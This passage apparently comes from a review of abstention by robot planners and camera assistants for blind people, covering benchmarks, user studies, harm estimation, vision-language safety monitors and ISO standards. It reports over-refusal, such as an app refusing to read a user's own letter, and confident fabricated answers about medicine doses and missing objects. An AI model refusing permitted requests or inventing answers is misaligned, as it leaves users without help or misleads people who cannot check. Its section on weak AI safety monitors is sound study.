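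| Reason to abstain and example | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Qwen 3.5 27B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing referent: "Give me the rubber duck", with no duck | 10.4% | 59.4% | 75.2% | 31.7% | 23.2% | 47.7% |
| Ambiguous referent: "the wooden block", with several | 0.0% | 2.4% | 6.0% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
| Underspecified intent: "Move that over there" | 19.3% | 23.7% | 20.5% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
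| Subjective intent: "my favorite drink" | 16.9% | 30.6% | 31.8% | 60.3% | 5.4% | 5.0% |
| Physical infeasibility: a keyboard inside a cup | 2.0% | 4.0% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Missing capability: "Does the orange smell bad?" | 8.5% | 17.9% | 44.8% | 19.6% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Contradiction: hand over a block without touching it | 29.0% | 26.5% | 36.3% | 16.6% | 5.4% | 28.6% |
| False premise: turn off a monitor that is already off | 3.6% | 7.2% | 28.5% | 7.0% | 7.6% | 15.5% |
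| All instructions | 12.9% | 26.4% | 39.0% | 16.5% | 9.2% | 18.8% |

"False premise" is narrower here than elsewhere because missing objects have their own row. The models' average score was highest on missing objects, at 41.3%, but the test used absent objects that would be surprising in the scene. A missing cup in a kitchen would probably fool them more often. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, the only one of the six models built for robots, scored below average on missing objects.

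More reasoning lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate when an object was missing, from 12.7% with no reasoning to 4.6% at the highest setting. The pattern was similar for questions about the position of lookalikes. An automatic judge sorted GPT-5.4's failures and found that the largest group, 964 plans, picked an arbitrary target, while another 430 invented one. In 287 cases the model planned to search for the object and then act, which may be reasonable for a robot that can move around, provided it stops if it finds nothing.

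On a sample of 1,000 instructions, prompts that explicitly permitted abstention raised the abstention rate from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini. However, the test has no instructions that a robot should carry out, so a planner that refused everything would score 100%. The exploring robot in Wu and colleagues' study refused almost everything when given a similar prompt.

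A planner's refusal also has to stop the controller. If the planner refuses but the software passes on an empty instruction, a controller like those Jang and colleagues tested would start moving anyway.

### Adding a reply or a stop

Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, trained a single model, IVA, to reply as well as move. They built it on LLARVA, which generates movements as tokens, the way a language model generates words, so IVA can write a sentence before it acts.

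The training data came from RLBench, another simulator, and had 800 runs for each task. About 20% of the runs contained absurd requests, such as "open the top elephant", to which the correct response was to say that there was no elephant and stop. About 65% contained plausible mistakes in a tenth of their steps. If the instruction was to close a safe and the scene had only a jar, the model learned to reply, "I don't see a safe in the current scene. Do you mean jar?"

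In August 2025, Hsieh and colleagues tested IVA on nine tasks with 25 runs each. It detected every plausible mistake. It also detected every absurd request in seven of the tasks and 80% of them in the other two. LLARVA detected none, but it had never been trained to reply. On ordinary instructions, IVA succeeded 42.7% of the time and LLARVA 38.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. Training IVA to object therefore didn't noticeably harm its performance on ordinary instructions, but it still failed more than half of them, so it isn't ready for use in a home.

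The near-perfect detection may also be largely due to the wording. No valid instruction in these tasks mentions an elephant, so a model could reject that request without looking at the scene. He and Chen, and Wu and colleagues, exposed this problem in other data by removing the images, but Hsieh and colleagues report no such test. They also say they haven't established how well IVA would work in the real world.

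The remedy that Wu and colleagues plan for questions would also suit training robots to follow instructions. "Pick up the cup" would be paired with one scene that has a cup on the table and another that has only a bowl. The training would also need many ordinary instructions, so that the model didn't learn to refuse everything.

The refusal must be an output that the robot's software can recognise, such as a special token or a separate yes/no decision. The software can then lock the arm, which would prevent the drift that occurred when models had to hold still by generating tiny movements. If the model offers an alternative, the arm should stay locked until the person accepts it. Otherwise, a robot that can't find any food to cut might suggest the cat instead and start cutting before the person answers.

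The robot has to decide whether the object is present before it starts moving, because the early part of a mistaken run can look much like a normal one. It also has to keep checking while it works, because someone may take a cup away after the arm has started towards it.

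## Camera assistants for blind and low-vision people

A blind person who asks a phone app whether their milk has expired often can't tell whether their photograph shows the date, so they may not know that the app can't answer from the picture. If the app invents a date, they usually can't check it by sight, and nothing in the reply shows that it was invented.

### Questions that blind people have asked

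*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of about 31,000 questions from blind people, who used an app released in 2011 to photograph something and record a spoken question about it. Ten crowd workers answered each question, and they could also reply that the image was too poor or didn't contain the answer.

For 28.63% of the questions, at least half the workers gave one of those two replies. Gurari and colleagues also report a figure of 34.6%, which comes from sorting the questions by answer type, so the two figures aren't interchangeable. The unanswerable questions include "What type of pills are these?" and "Can you please tell me what the oven temperature is set to?" Some photographs were blurred or dark, some had a finger over the lens, and others missed the object.

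The dataset probably underrepresents questions about medicine labels and letters, because the researchers removed images that showed prescriptions, addresses and other private details. The share of unanswerable questions could be higher or lower for medicine labels and letters than for the dataset as a whole.

The most common question is "What is this?", and fewer than 5% of the questions have a yes/no answer. A language prior is less useful for guessing the answers to these open-ended questions than for guessing the answer to "Is there a clock?". But someone who asks what type of pills are in a picture is still assuming that it shows pills, and can't easily check.

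Models from 2018 that were trained on VQA v2 scored 13–15%. Training on the new questions raised this to about 47%, compared with 75% for people. On unanswerable questions, the same training raised scores from 6–7% to 77–81%. Some of that gain may come from a kind of language prior, since "unanswerable" was a very common answer in the new training data.

The photographs alone were a good predictor of which questions had no answer. A classifier given only the image reached an average precision of 64, compared with about 29 for random ranking. Adding the question raised it to 71.7. An image-quality check like the one Ferdous recommends could therefore catch many of these cases before a model answers.

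Those models are long out of date, but the VAD-R and MoHoBench results showed that newer ones don't reliably give cautious answers when the evidence is poor.

### Two weeks of everyday use

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how people use such an assistant in daily life. Twenty blind and low-vision people, aged 19 to 75, each used an app called VisionPal for two weeks between October and December 2024. They took a photograph, heard a one-sentence description from GPT-4o, and could then ask follow-up questions. After each use, they filled in a short survey.

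The study collected 551 diary entries, and participants asked follow-up questions in 375 of them (68%). They used the app to identify medicines, confirm dosages, look for allergens and find out whether food was cooked. One participant used it at the gym to make sure her guide dog was still beside the treadmill, and another tried it on a pedestrian crossing light. The researchers had told all participants not to base critical decisions solely on the app. People still asked about medicines, though they may have checked the answers in other ways.

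Of the opening descriptions, 91.8% contained nothing false, but the answers to follow-up questions were much worse. The table covers the 549 questions that the researchers judged answerable from the photograph.

| Response | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
| Declined | 59 | 10.8% |
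| Ignored the question, or a technical failure | 22 | 4.0% |

The published rate of false answers, 22.2%, is a share of all 549 questions, including the 81 the app did not answer. Of the 468 answers it gave, 122 contained something false, a risk of 26%.

Reading text was the most common request and had the most errors. The app answered about 118 of these 156 questions, and 54 of the answers (46%) contained something false. Many of the mistakes were small, such as 200 mg instead of 100 mg, a wrong cooking time or a wrong address. These are hard to notice because the wrong answer is just as plausible as the right one. They may also have different causes. The app could get a cooking time wrong by misreading a digit or by giving the usual time for that kind of food, and the study wasn't designed to tell which happened.

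The table leaves out 77 of the participants' questions, which the researchers judged unanswerable. When text was unreadable, the app still tended to give a confident-sounding answer, so people probably heard something false more than 26% of the time.

The strongest models of December 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4o and may read labels much better. But all the participants had used similar apps before, and beginners might find it harder to take a usable photograph or spot a doubtful answer.

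### How people discover a mistake

Participants gave the app an average trust rating of 3.76 out of 5, where 4 means "trustworthy". Only 26 of the 446 completed surveys had a rating of 1 or 2, even though 122 answers contained something false. These counts aren't directly comparable, because each rating covered a whole entry, including the usually accurate description. Still, low ratings typically came from people who had discovered the error by acting on the answer or asking someone sighted.

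One participant asked the app whether there was blue mould on his cheese. The app said there was none, but a friend nearby saw some. If the friend hadn't been there, the answer might have earned a good rating. Another participant learned that the app had misread a seat number when the error caused confusion as he boarded a plane. Trust ratings from users who can't see the photograph are therefore weak evidence that an assistant is accurate.

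Blind people interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues (2024) described checking answers with their other senses or with a sighted person's help, as cited by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues. In the earlier studies they review, people also reworded their questions or tried to get the information another way. In the diary study, a man setting up a printer challenged the app's false claim that the machine had braille markings.

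These checks work for only some facts. A user can feel that a braille label is missing and can often smell that milk is sour, but can't use touch or smell to tell a 100 mg tablet from a 200 mg one in an identical bottle. Asking the same model again is also a weak check, because it may well repeat its mistake.

People may also check less over time. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking the app's answers after it was repeatedly right. But accuracy in this study depended heavily on the task, so someone who learned to trust the app from its scene descriptions would trust it too much when it read a label.

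### When the assistant admits doubt

For *Sighted by Default*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 blind and low-vision people, seven of whom had used AI assistants. Unreliable answers frustrated all seven. One woman described an assistant that used information from the internet to fill in the parts it couldn't make out. She added that "it doesn't even tell me it can't see clearly". The researchers trace this to the assistants' built-in assumption that the user can see the scene too and will notice a mistake.

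They then built VIA-Agent, which answers questions about live video from a phone. They instructed its vision-language model to rate its confidence in each claim before replying. The model states the claims it is confident about, adds "I think" or a similar phrase to uncertain ones, and replaces the least certain with a statement that it can't identify the object.

Nine people tried VIA-Agent and Doubao, a general-purpose assistant from ByteDance with live video, on finding objects and walking to a destination. In object identification, Doubao was right 88.7% of the time and VIA-Agent 94.2%. Doubao gave confident wrong answers about 11% of the time, so nearly all its mistakes came without warning. VIA-Agent gave them about 3% of the time, which was only about half of its mistakes.

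VIA-Agent's confident claims were right 96% of the time and its hedged claims 81%, so a hedge was some indication that a claim might be wrong. Still, an assistant that withheld every hedged claim would have deprived users of many useful answers. One participant said that "I'm not sure" is a cue to double-check, which is more helpful than pretending to know.

Users didn't seem to trust VIA-Agent less for admitting doubt. They rated their trust in it at 6.22 out of 7, compared with 5.11 for Doubao. When Zhao and colleagues removed the confidence check and tested the system on a cluttered indoor route, the rating fell to 4.67. These differences are rough because only nine people took part, and VIA-Agent also differed from Doubao in giving shorter replies that kept to the user's goal.

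### Searching for a cup in an unfamiliar room

An accurate answer such as "The cup is on the table" may still be hard to use, because it doesn't tell a blind person how to get to the table or where to put their hand. In *Touvigation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system to give these directions using an iPhone worn on the chest.

The system first identifies the object from several views, using an object detector and an online language model that also receives the object's measured size and height. It then stores the object's position in a three-dimensional map, so it can keep guiding the user when the object is out of view. It gives directions as clock positions and distances in the user's own steps. Within about 75 cm of the object, the system switches to guiding the hand and gives distances in palm widths. It also describes what the object should feel like.

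Twelve blind adults searched two unfamiliar rooms for a thermos cup, with other objects nearby as distractors and a four-minute limit. Each person made four searches with Touvigation, four with the July 2026 version of Doubao on the same kind of phone, and four without an assistant.

| | Touvigation | Doubao | Unaided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the cup | 48 of 48 | 28 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Average time, counting failures as 240 seconds | 78 s | 170 s | 106 s |
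| Average time, successful searches only | 78 s | 123 s | 82 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 24 | 50 | 44 |
| "I felt safe while moving" (0–5) | 4.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

People did better with no assistant than with Doubao. The comparison somewhat favors unaided search, because the researchers gave a hint about the cup's location, such as "on a table", only in the unaided searches. Touvigation's advantage over unaided search was mostly in reliability and effort, since successful searches took about the same time either way.

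Twelve of the 20 failures with Doubao were searches that ran out of time, and in the other eight the person went for the wrong object. Language priors can explain at most some of these failures. Participants also had to deal with replies that arrived after they had moved and directions that were hard to turn into steps. When an instruction conflicted with what they felt, they often couldn't tell whether the reply was late, the model had made something up, they had misunderstood it or they had turned too far.

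Touvigation's descriptions of how the cup should feel let people check the answer themselves. One participant could tell the cup from objects of a similar shape because she knew it was metal. For an object within reach, checking by touch may be a better safeguard than a confidence score, because it doesn't depend on the model's estimate of its own reliability.

However, the researchers placed the cup in the room before every trial, so an assistant could always assume it was there without hurting its results. A fuller test would include some searches with no cup, to find out how long Wang and colleagues' system would keep someone searching, or whether it would guide them to a vase instead.

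### Steps and moving hazards

Using a camera assistant while walking is riskier than using one to search a room for a cup, because a person may reach a step before they can check the assistant's description. In *Small yet Assistive*, Choudhary, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 500 million parameters to describe scenes for people with low vision. It is small enough to run on a mid-range phone without an internet connection, but each description takes about 27 seconds on the phone they tested.

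The researchers counted how often the model's descriptions of 458 test videos included various kinds of information. Training raised the rate from 16% to 66% for moving hazards, but only from 4% to 5% for step changes. The researchers attribute this to the training data, in which stairs and kerbs are rare.

These figures come from matching keywords, so a description counts even if it mentions a step that isn't there or a distance that is wrong. The trained model scored 100% for mentioning distances, but a language model that judged the descriptions gave them only 2.42 out of 10 for accuracy. In the published examples, a television, a door, a desk, a stove and a dining table are all "approximately 1 meter ahead". That may be a stock phrase the model learned, since the distances in its training descriptions were another model's visual estimates, not measurements.

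The training also discouraged expressions of doubt by lowering the reward by 0.20 when a description contained phrases such as "appears to be" or "I cannot". The reward rose by up to 0.24 for words such as "left" and "ahead". The penalty was larger for missing a hazard (0.30) than for raising a false alarm (0.10), which makes sense for someone walking. But penalising hedging discourages the behaviour that helped VIA-Agent's users decide when to double-check.

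Choudhary and colleagues warn that the system isn't reliable enough for blind people to navigate safely on their own. Slow replies also make such assistants harder to use at a road crossing. VIA-Agent usually replied within about three seconds, but one reply in a hundred took more than 14 seconds. Its developers don't present it as a tool for split-second obstacle avoidance.

A white cane detects a kerb or a step on contact, with no delay and no language prior. In *From White Canes to Edge AI*, Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 108 studies of navigation aids and found that canes and guide dogs remain widely used and trusted, partly because they leave the user's hearing free for traffic. A cane can't read a sign or detect a branch at head height, so a camera can still add plenty. It is safer to use the assistant alongside the cane, and never to treat a missing warning about a step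 as evidence that the ground is level.

### What people lose when an assistant refuses

An assistant that declined every doubtful question would avoid many of these errors, but its users would lose much of what they value in it. That loss is the penalty for abstaining in the threshold rule. Before such apps, a blind person often had to ask someone sighted. Gurari and colleagues point out that human helpers can cost money, take minutes to reply and see private information.

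*AIDEN* (Marquez-Carpintero, Gomez-Donoso and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of an app that reads text, answers questions and uses vibration to guide users to objects. It found high satisfaction and a sense of greater autonomy among 28 visually impaired people. Feeling more independent matters in its own right, but as the diary study's trust ratings show, it doesn't mean the answers are correct. *NaviNote* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured performance directly. In a public square that the researchers had scanned beforehand, 14 of 16 blind and low-vision people navigated successfully with the system, compared with 6 using the baseline. The system works out the phone's position from the scan, so the user doesn't have to aim the camera at the destination.

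Refusals in the diary study were often unhelpful. All 59 in the table were to questions that could be answered from the photograph, and many seem to have been about privacy rather than missing evidence. The app read one man's letter aloud, including details of his salary, but refused to read similar details from another participant's mail. If the letter belongs to the person asking, refusing to read it doesn't protect anyone's privacy, and the person may have to show it to a neighbour instead.

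Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues propose nine behaviours that would make a model a better visual assistant.

| Behaviour | What the assistant would do |
| --- | --- |
| Neutral factual communication | Describe the pizza without calling it delicious |
| Adaptive communication | Agree early on how much detail the person wants |
| Goal-oriented collaboration | Ask what the person is trying to do and keep to it |
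| Content quality guidance | Explain how to retake the photograph, such as by turning the can slowly |
| Comprehensive information | Give a best guess with a caveat instead of leaving something out |
| Contextual self-awareness | Adapt to the person's abilities and situation |
| Privacy protection | Point out that an address is in view and explain how to avoid showing it |
| Transparent uncertainty | State how confident it is and what it can't determine |
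| Graceful hand-off | Refer the person to a specialist or a manual when it lacks the knowledge |

These proposals are based on the diaries, interviews and earlier research, and the researchers haven't tested whether following them reduces errors. Guidance on retaking the photograph looks the most useful for unanswerable questions, because a better photograph can make the question answerable. A best guess is fine for the colour of a shirt, but answering "probably 100 mg" from an unclear medicine label could do more harm than asking for another photograph.

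A caveat also has to be something the person can act on. In one of the researchers' examples, the assistant is moderately confident that some fruit is ripe and suggests checking its softness and smell, which a blind person can do. In another, it identifies a chocolate cake and advises checking the nutritional label for allergens. The person can't read the label, so the assistant should offer to read it and help them point the camera at it.

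## Estimating the hazard and choosing safeguards

A wrong answer about a chocolate cake may do no harm or may put someone in hospital, depending on who eats it. To compare such risks, a developer can multiply the steps that lead from a question to an injury:

expected harm = *N* × *q* × *a* × *d* × *u* × *s*

Here *N* is the number of questions people ask, and *q* is the share the system should decline. The system answers a share *a* of those anyway, and a share *d* of these answers are wrong in the dangerous direction. Someone acts on a share *u* of the dangerous answers without checking, and *s* is the average harm when they do. Each share is taken from the cases counted in the previous step, so the formula works even if the steps affect one another.

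### From 1,000 questions to 185 unfounded answers

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 32.4% of questions had no reliable answer, so a robot that hears 1,000 household questions should decline about 324. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on their AbstainEQA test, declined 42.8% of such questions. At that rate, it would give unfounded answers to about 185 of the 324, while people doing the same task would answer about 29. Based on its published recall and precision, Gemini would also decline about 27 of the 676 questions it could have answered.

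The figure of 185 is only illustrative because it combines rates from two sets of questions. The 32.4% comes from the survey, but the 42.8% comes from a test with roughly equal numbers of five kinds of unanswerable question, and a real household's mix may be very different. Gemini would answer only about 44 of the 324 questions if they all asked for evidence that the recording lacked, but about 310 if they were all ambiguous, like the question about the white cabinet.

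Most of the 185 answers would probably be harmless, and some would be right by luck. The later factors in the formula separate these from the dangerous ones. The next table uses invented values and starts with 100 unfounded answers to each of three questions. One point of harm equals one minute of wasted searching.

| | "Is the bathroom floor wet?" | "Is the stove still hot?" | "Where's the remote control?" |
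| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfounded answers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong in the harmful direction | 10 ("no", but it's wet) | 5 ("no", but it's hot) | 60 (wrong place) |
| Acted on without checking | 8 | 1 | 60 |
| Average harm each time | 200 points | 500 points | 2 points |
| Total harm | 1,600 points | 500 points | 120 points |

The robot is wrong about the remote far more often than about the floor or the stove, but its mistakes about the remote do the least harm. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore make the remote look like the most serious of the three problems.

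Wrong answers about the stove do less harm here than wrong answers about the floor because people can feel the heat before they touch the stove. That protection disappears if the robot acts on its own answer, for example by putting a plastic bowl on the stove. If it acted on all five dangerous answers, the same answers would cause 2,500 points of harm instead of 500.

Language priors also affect the direction of the errors. In this example, a robot that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, but all of its mistakes are dangerous because it says a wet floor isn't wet. People may be more likely to ask when they have reason to suspect that the floor is wet, such as the sound of a shower. In that case, more than 10 of the 100 answers would be wrong.

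Severity is probably the hardest factor to estimate, and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The calculation is therefore better for deciding which questions need the most protection than for showing that a robot is safe. The threshold rule can also use the severity estimate as the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Safeguards that fail for different reasons

A second safeguard is worth adding only if it often works when the first one fails:

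chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous answers. If their failures are independent, only 1% of dangerous answers get past both. If the second always fails when the first does, 10% get past both, and the second adds no protection. Asking the same model the same question about the same photograph twice is close to this worst case.

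| Safeguard | Why it might fail along with the model | What it can't prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance and contact sensors | Rarely, because they don't use words or learned expectations about the scene | Harm to an object that the robot is supposed to touch |
| Separate object detector | The same dark image or lookalike may mislead both | Errors about things outside the picture |
| Second look | The same model may repeat its guess | Errors about things that the new view doesn't show either |
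| Confirmation by a person | The person may rely on the robot's description | Errors that the person can't see or has stopped checking for |
| Limits on force and speed | Rarely, if they work separately from the model | Harm from heat, sharp edges or false information |

An independent safeguard may not be enough for the robot that mistakes a cat for food. A distance sensor would detect the cat, but it would also detect a cake, and the robot has to touch a cake to cut it. A force limit wouldn't help much either, since a sharp knife needs little force.

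A separate detector could search for food and animals before the robot picks up the knife. The robot's software should compare the detector's result with the model's answer and lock the arm if they disagree. Passing the result to the model as advice would be a weaker safeguard, because models' answers often contradicted a simulated detector that was always right.

A second look is most useful when it provides new evidence, for example when moving the camera reveals the date on a milk carton.

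How well confirmation works depends on what the robot asks or shows. Someone in the next room may say yes to "Shall I cut the top?" without seeing it, but a live picture with the target outlined would let a sighted person notice the cat. A blind person would need another way to check, such as touching the object while the arm is locked. People can also get into the habit of approving frequent requests without looking, so the robot should save requests for actions that could cause serious harm.

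The safeguards on movement don't prevent the harm that a false statement about the bathroom floor can cause, because the robot can make that statement without moving. To avoid making it, the robot would have to go and look at the floor, use a moisture sensor or report that the floor's condition is unknown.

### Vision-language models as safety monitors

A developer might instead use a vision-language model to watch the robot and warn of danger. Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (November 2026) tested this in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, using recordings from three sets of robots. One set moved among people indoors, another avoided obstacles indoors, and the third travelled through outdoor crowds.

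The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, all open-weight models with 7–8 billion parameters. Each model received between 2 and 32 recent camera images and had to classify the situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. In half of the 96 configurations, the model also received data on the robot's movement and its distance from obstacles.

The best accuracy was 73.4%, but a monitor that always answered "safe" would have done almost as well, because 71.6% of the 34,912 images were safe. No configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe images, or about 15 of 1,419.

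The models did better at warning in advance. Farooq and colleagues treated "potentially unsafe" as a warning and calculated how early it had to come:

time needed = reaction time + speed / braking deceleration + safety margin

In a hypothetical example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared needs one second to stop. If reaction time and the safety margin add half a second each, the warning must come at least two seconds before the danger. In the study, a warning counted as actionable if it left enough time for reaction, braking and the safety margin, but came no more than a set number of seconds earlier than necessary. The table uses the study's most generous allowance, five seconds, for the 86 unsafe events.

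| Model and input | Actionable | Too early | Too late | No warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 6 images and sensor data | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

InternVL with six images warned before 84 of the 86 events, but a monitor that warned constantly would have done so before all 86. Most of InternVL's warnings came too early, and this configuration misclassified 46% of the images. Slowing down too early is safer than colliding, but a robot that slowed at every early warning might get little done.

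With camera images alone and long histories, InternVL tended to give higher confidence scores to its wrong answers than to its correct ones, so a confidence threshold would have kept many of the wrong answers. Qwen2.5-VL usually gave higher scores to its correct answers.

Farooq and colleagues based the correct labels mainly on distance and contact measurements. For example, they labeled a situation unsafe if the indoor robot in the second set came within 35 cm of an obstacle in front of it. A simple program with the same measurements could reproduce those labels almost perfectly, so the study can't fairly compare models with sensors. It does suggest that a distance sensor is the better tool when the danger is being too close. The study doesn't test dangers that such a sensor can't detect, such as a hot stove, where a model might be more useful.

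### Errors in judging collisions

Larger models also struggle to tell whether a robot is touching something. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, May 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on simulated robots sharing rooms with people. "Collision grounding" means connecting what the cameras show to the position and shape of the robot's body.

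Each clip had three moments. In one task, the model had to decide whether the robot was moving safely, touching its surroundings or touching a person. In the other, it had to warn of a collision within about a second. The scores below are from tests with several camera views available. They are Macro-F1 scores, the average of the F1 scores for the three possible answers.

| | Current state | Early warning | False alarms on near misses |
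| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | 47.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2% | 48.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46.3% | 40.8% | 34.0% |
| Human expert | 74.1% | 75.3% | 22.2% |

The expert answered only some of the clips, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Gemini Robotics-ER, the model built for robots, raised fewer false alarms than the others but had the lowest scores on both tasks.

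Collisions with furniture and walls were the hardest to recognise. Accuracy on these averaged 21.5% across all models and inputs, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. Accuracy was 76–79% when the robot was safe, so the models tended to answer "safe". In one type of error, a wall filled the view of the robot's arm camera, but the model's explanation was that the robot's body was behind the camera and therefore wasn't touching anything. When the robot was about to collide with its surroundings, in about half the errors the model identified a nearby person as the hazard instead.

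Adding depth images, which show how far away each point is, didn't reliably help. A map of the robot's and person's paths reduced false alarms to 6–34%, but it made all three models worse at judging the current state.

The expert also found collisions with the surroundings the hardest, because no camera showed the whole robot and light contact may leave no visible sign. A contact sensor doesn't have this problem. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on real indoor recordings, asking it to tell safe distances from near-collisions. It was right 52% of the time, about chance, and raised an alarm in 10 of 12 near-collisions.

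Most of these errors involve geometry rather than language priors. They still weaken the case for using one vision-language model to guard another, especially if both use the same cameras. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 may do better than the models tested, but a developer would need to show that before relying on them.

### What standards and law require

ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014) is the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for personal care robots. It builds on ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machinery. Manufacturers have to identify hazards, estimate the risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. The standard lists "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions" as a separate hazard. A consumer guide from BSI, the British standards body, also includes such decisions among the risks that manufacturers should assess.

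The 2014 edition was still current in June 2026, when ISO listed its replacement as a final draft in the approval phase. ISO had registered the replacement for formal approval nearly a year earlier.

An earlier draft of the new edition (ISO, 2024) rates a risk by its severity, its probability and the possibility of avoiding it. These closely match the factors in the calculation above, since checking an answer is one way to avoid harm. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) shows how a manufacturer can record such ratings. Its risk table pairs each danger with a protective measure, such as automatic brakes in case someone loads the wrong program. A manufacturer could add a row for a robot saying that a hot stove is cold.

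For autonomous decisions, the 2024 draft covers safe design, protective measures, information for users and testing. Warning users in the manual that the robot can make mistakes is therefore only part of the manufacturer's job.

These documents cover a robot that acts on a wrong answer, but they don't specifically address wrong answers from learned models. Neither the clause titles nor the list of main changes in the 2024 draft mentions machine learning. ISO guidance (2019) says that the 2014 edition assumed fairly simple autonomous decisions, and that ISO would probably expand the relevant clause as robots became more autonomous.

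Under the guidance, if someone uses the robot as intended, the manufacturer is fully responsible for its autonomous actions and must judge which decisions the robot can safely make alone. The guidance includes "information as well as objects" among the things a servant robot provides, which is a good reason to include spoken answers in the assessment. If the robot dispenses medicine to a patient, the manufacturer should also consider medical device standards. A phone app for blind people isn't a robot, so ISO 13482 doesn't cover it.

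The two editions may differ on whether they cover the cat. The 2014 edition includes domestic animals "where appropriate", but the 2024 draft's scope is limited primarily to human safety and doesn't mention animals.

A separate document from ISO (2021) explains how to include machine learning in a machine's risk assessment. It applies only to systems designed to act within specific limits, and it excludes AI used in safety sensors and other safety-related controls. It therefore would not cover a vision-language model that decides when to stop a robot.

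In the EU, a product that follows an officially recognised standard can be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 was written to support the older Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, and the 2024 draft has an annex linking it to the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230. The presumption covers only what is within the standard's scope, so a certificate under ISO 13482 isn't evidence that a robot will decline questions it can't answer. Buyers should also ask for the results of tests on such questions.

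### Evidence of actual injuries

None of the experiments described above traced an injury to a system that answered an unanswerable question. The wet floor and cat examples are hypothetical. The lack of reported injuries is weak evidence that such injuries are rare, because most of the experiments used photographs, recordings or simulators, where nobody could get hurt.

Such injuries would also be hard to identify afterwards. If someone slips in the bathroom, an investigator may record a wet floor and never learn that a robot had called it dry. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes ethical risk assessment as the counterpart to accident investigation, because it tries to prevent accidents at the design stage. Both need a record of what the system did. A question-answering robot's record should include the question, the answer, the images it used and when it took them. From the words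 "the floor is dry" alone, an investigator couldn't tell whether the robot had misread a picture of the floor or had never been in the bathroom.
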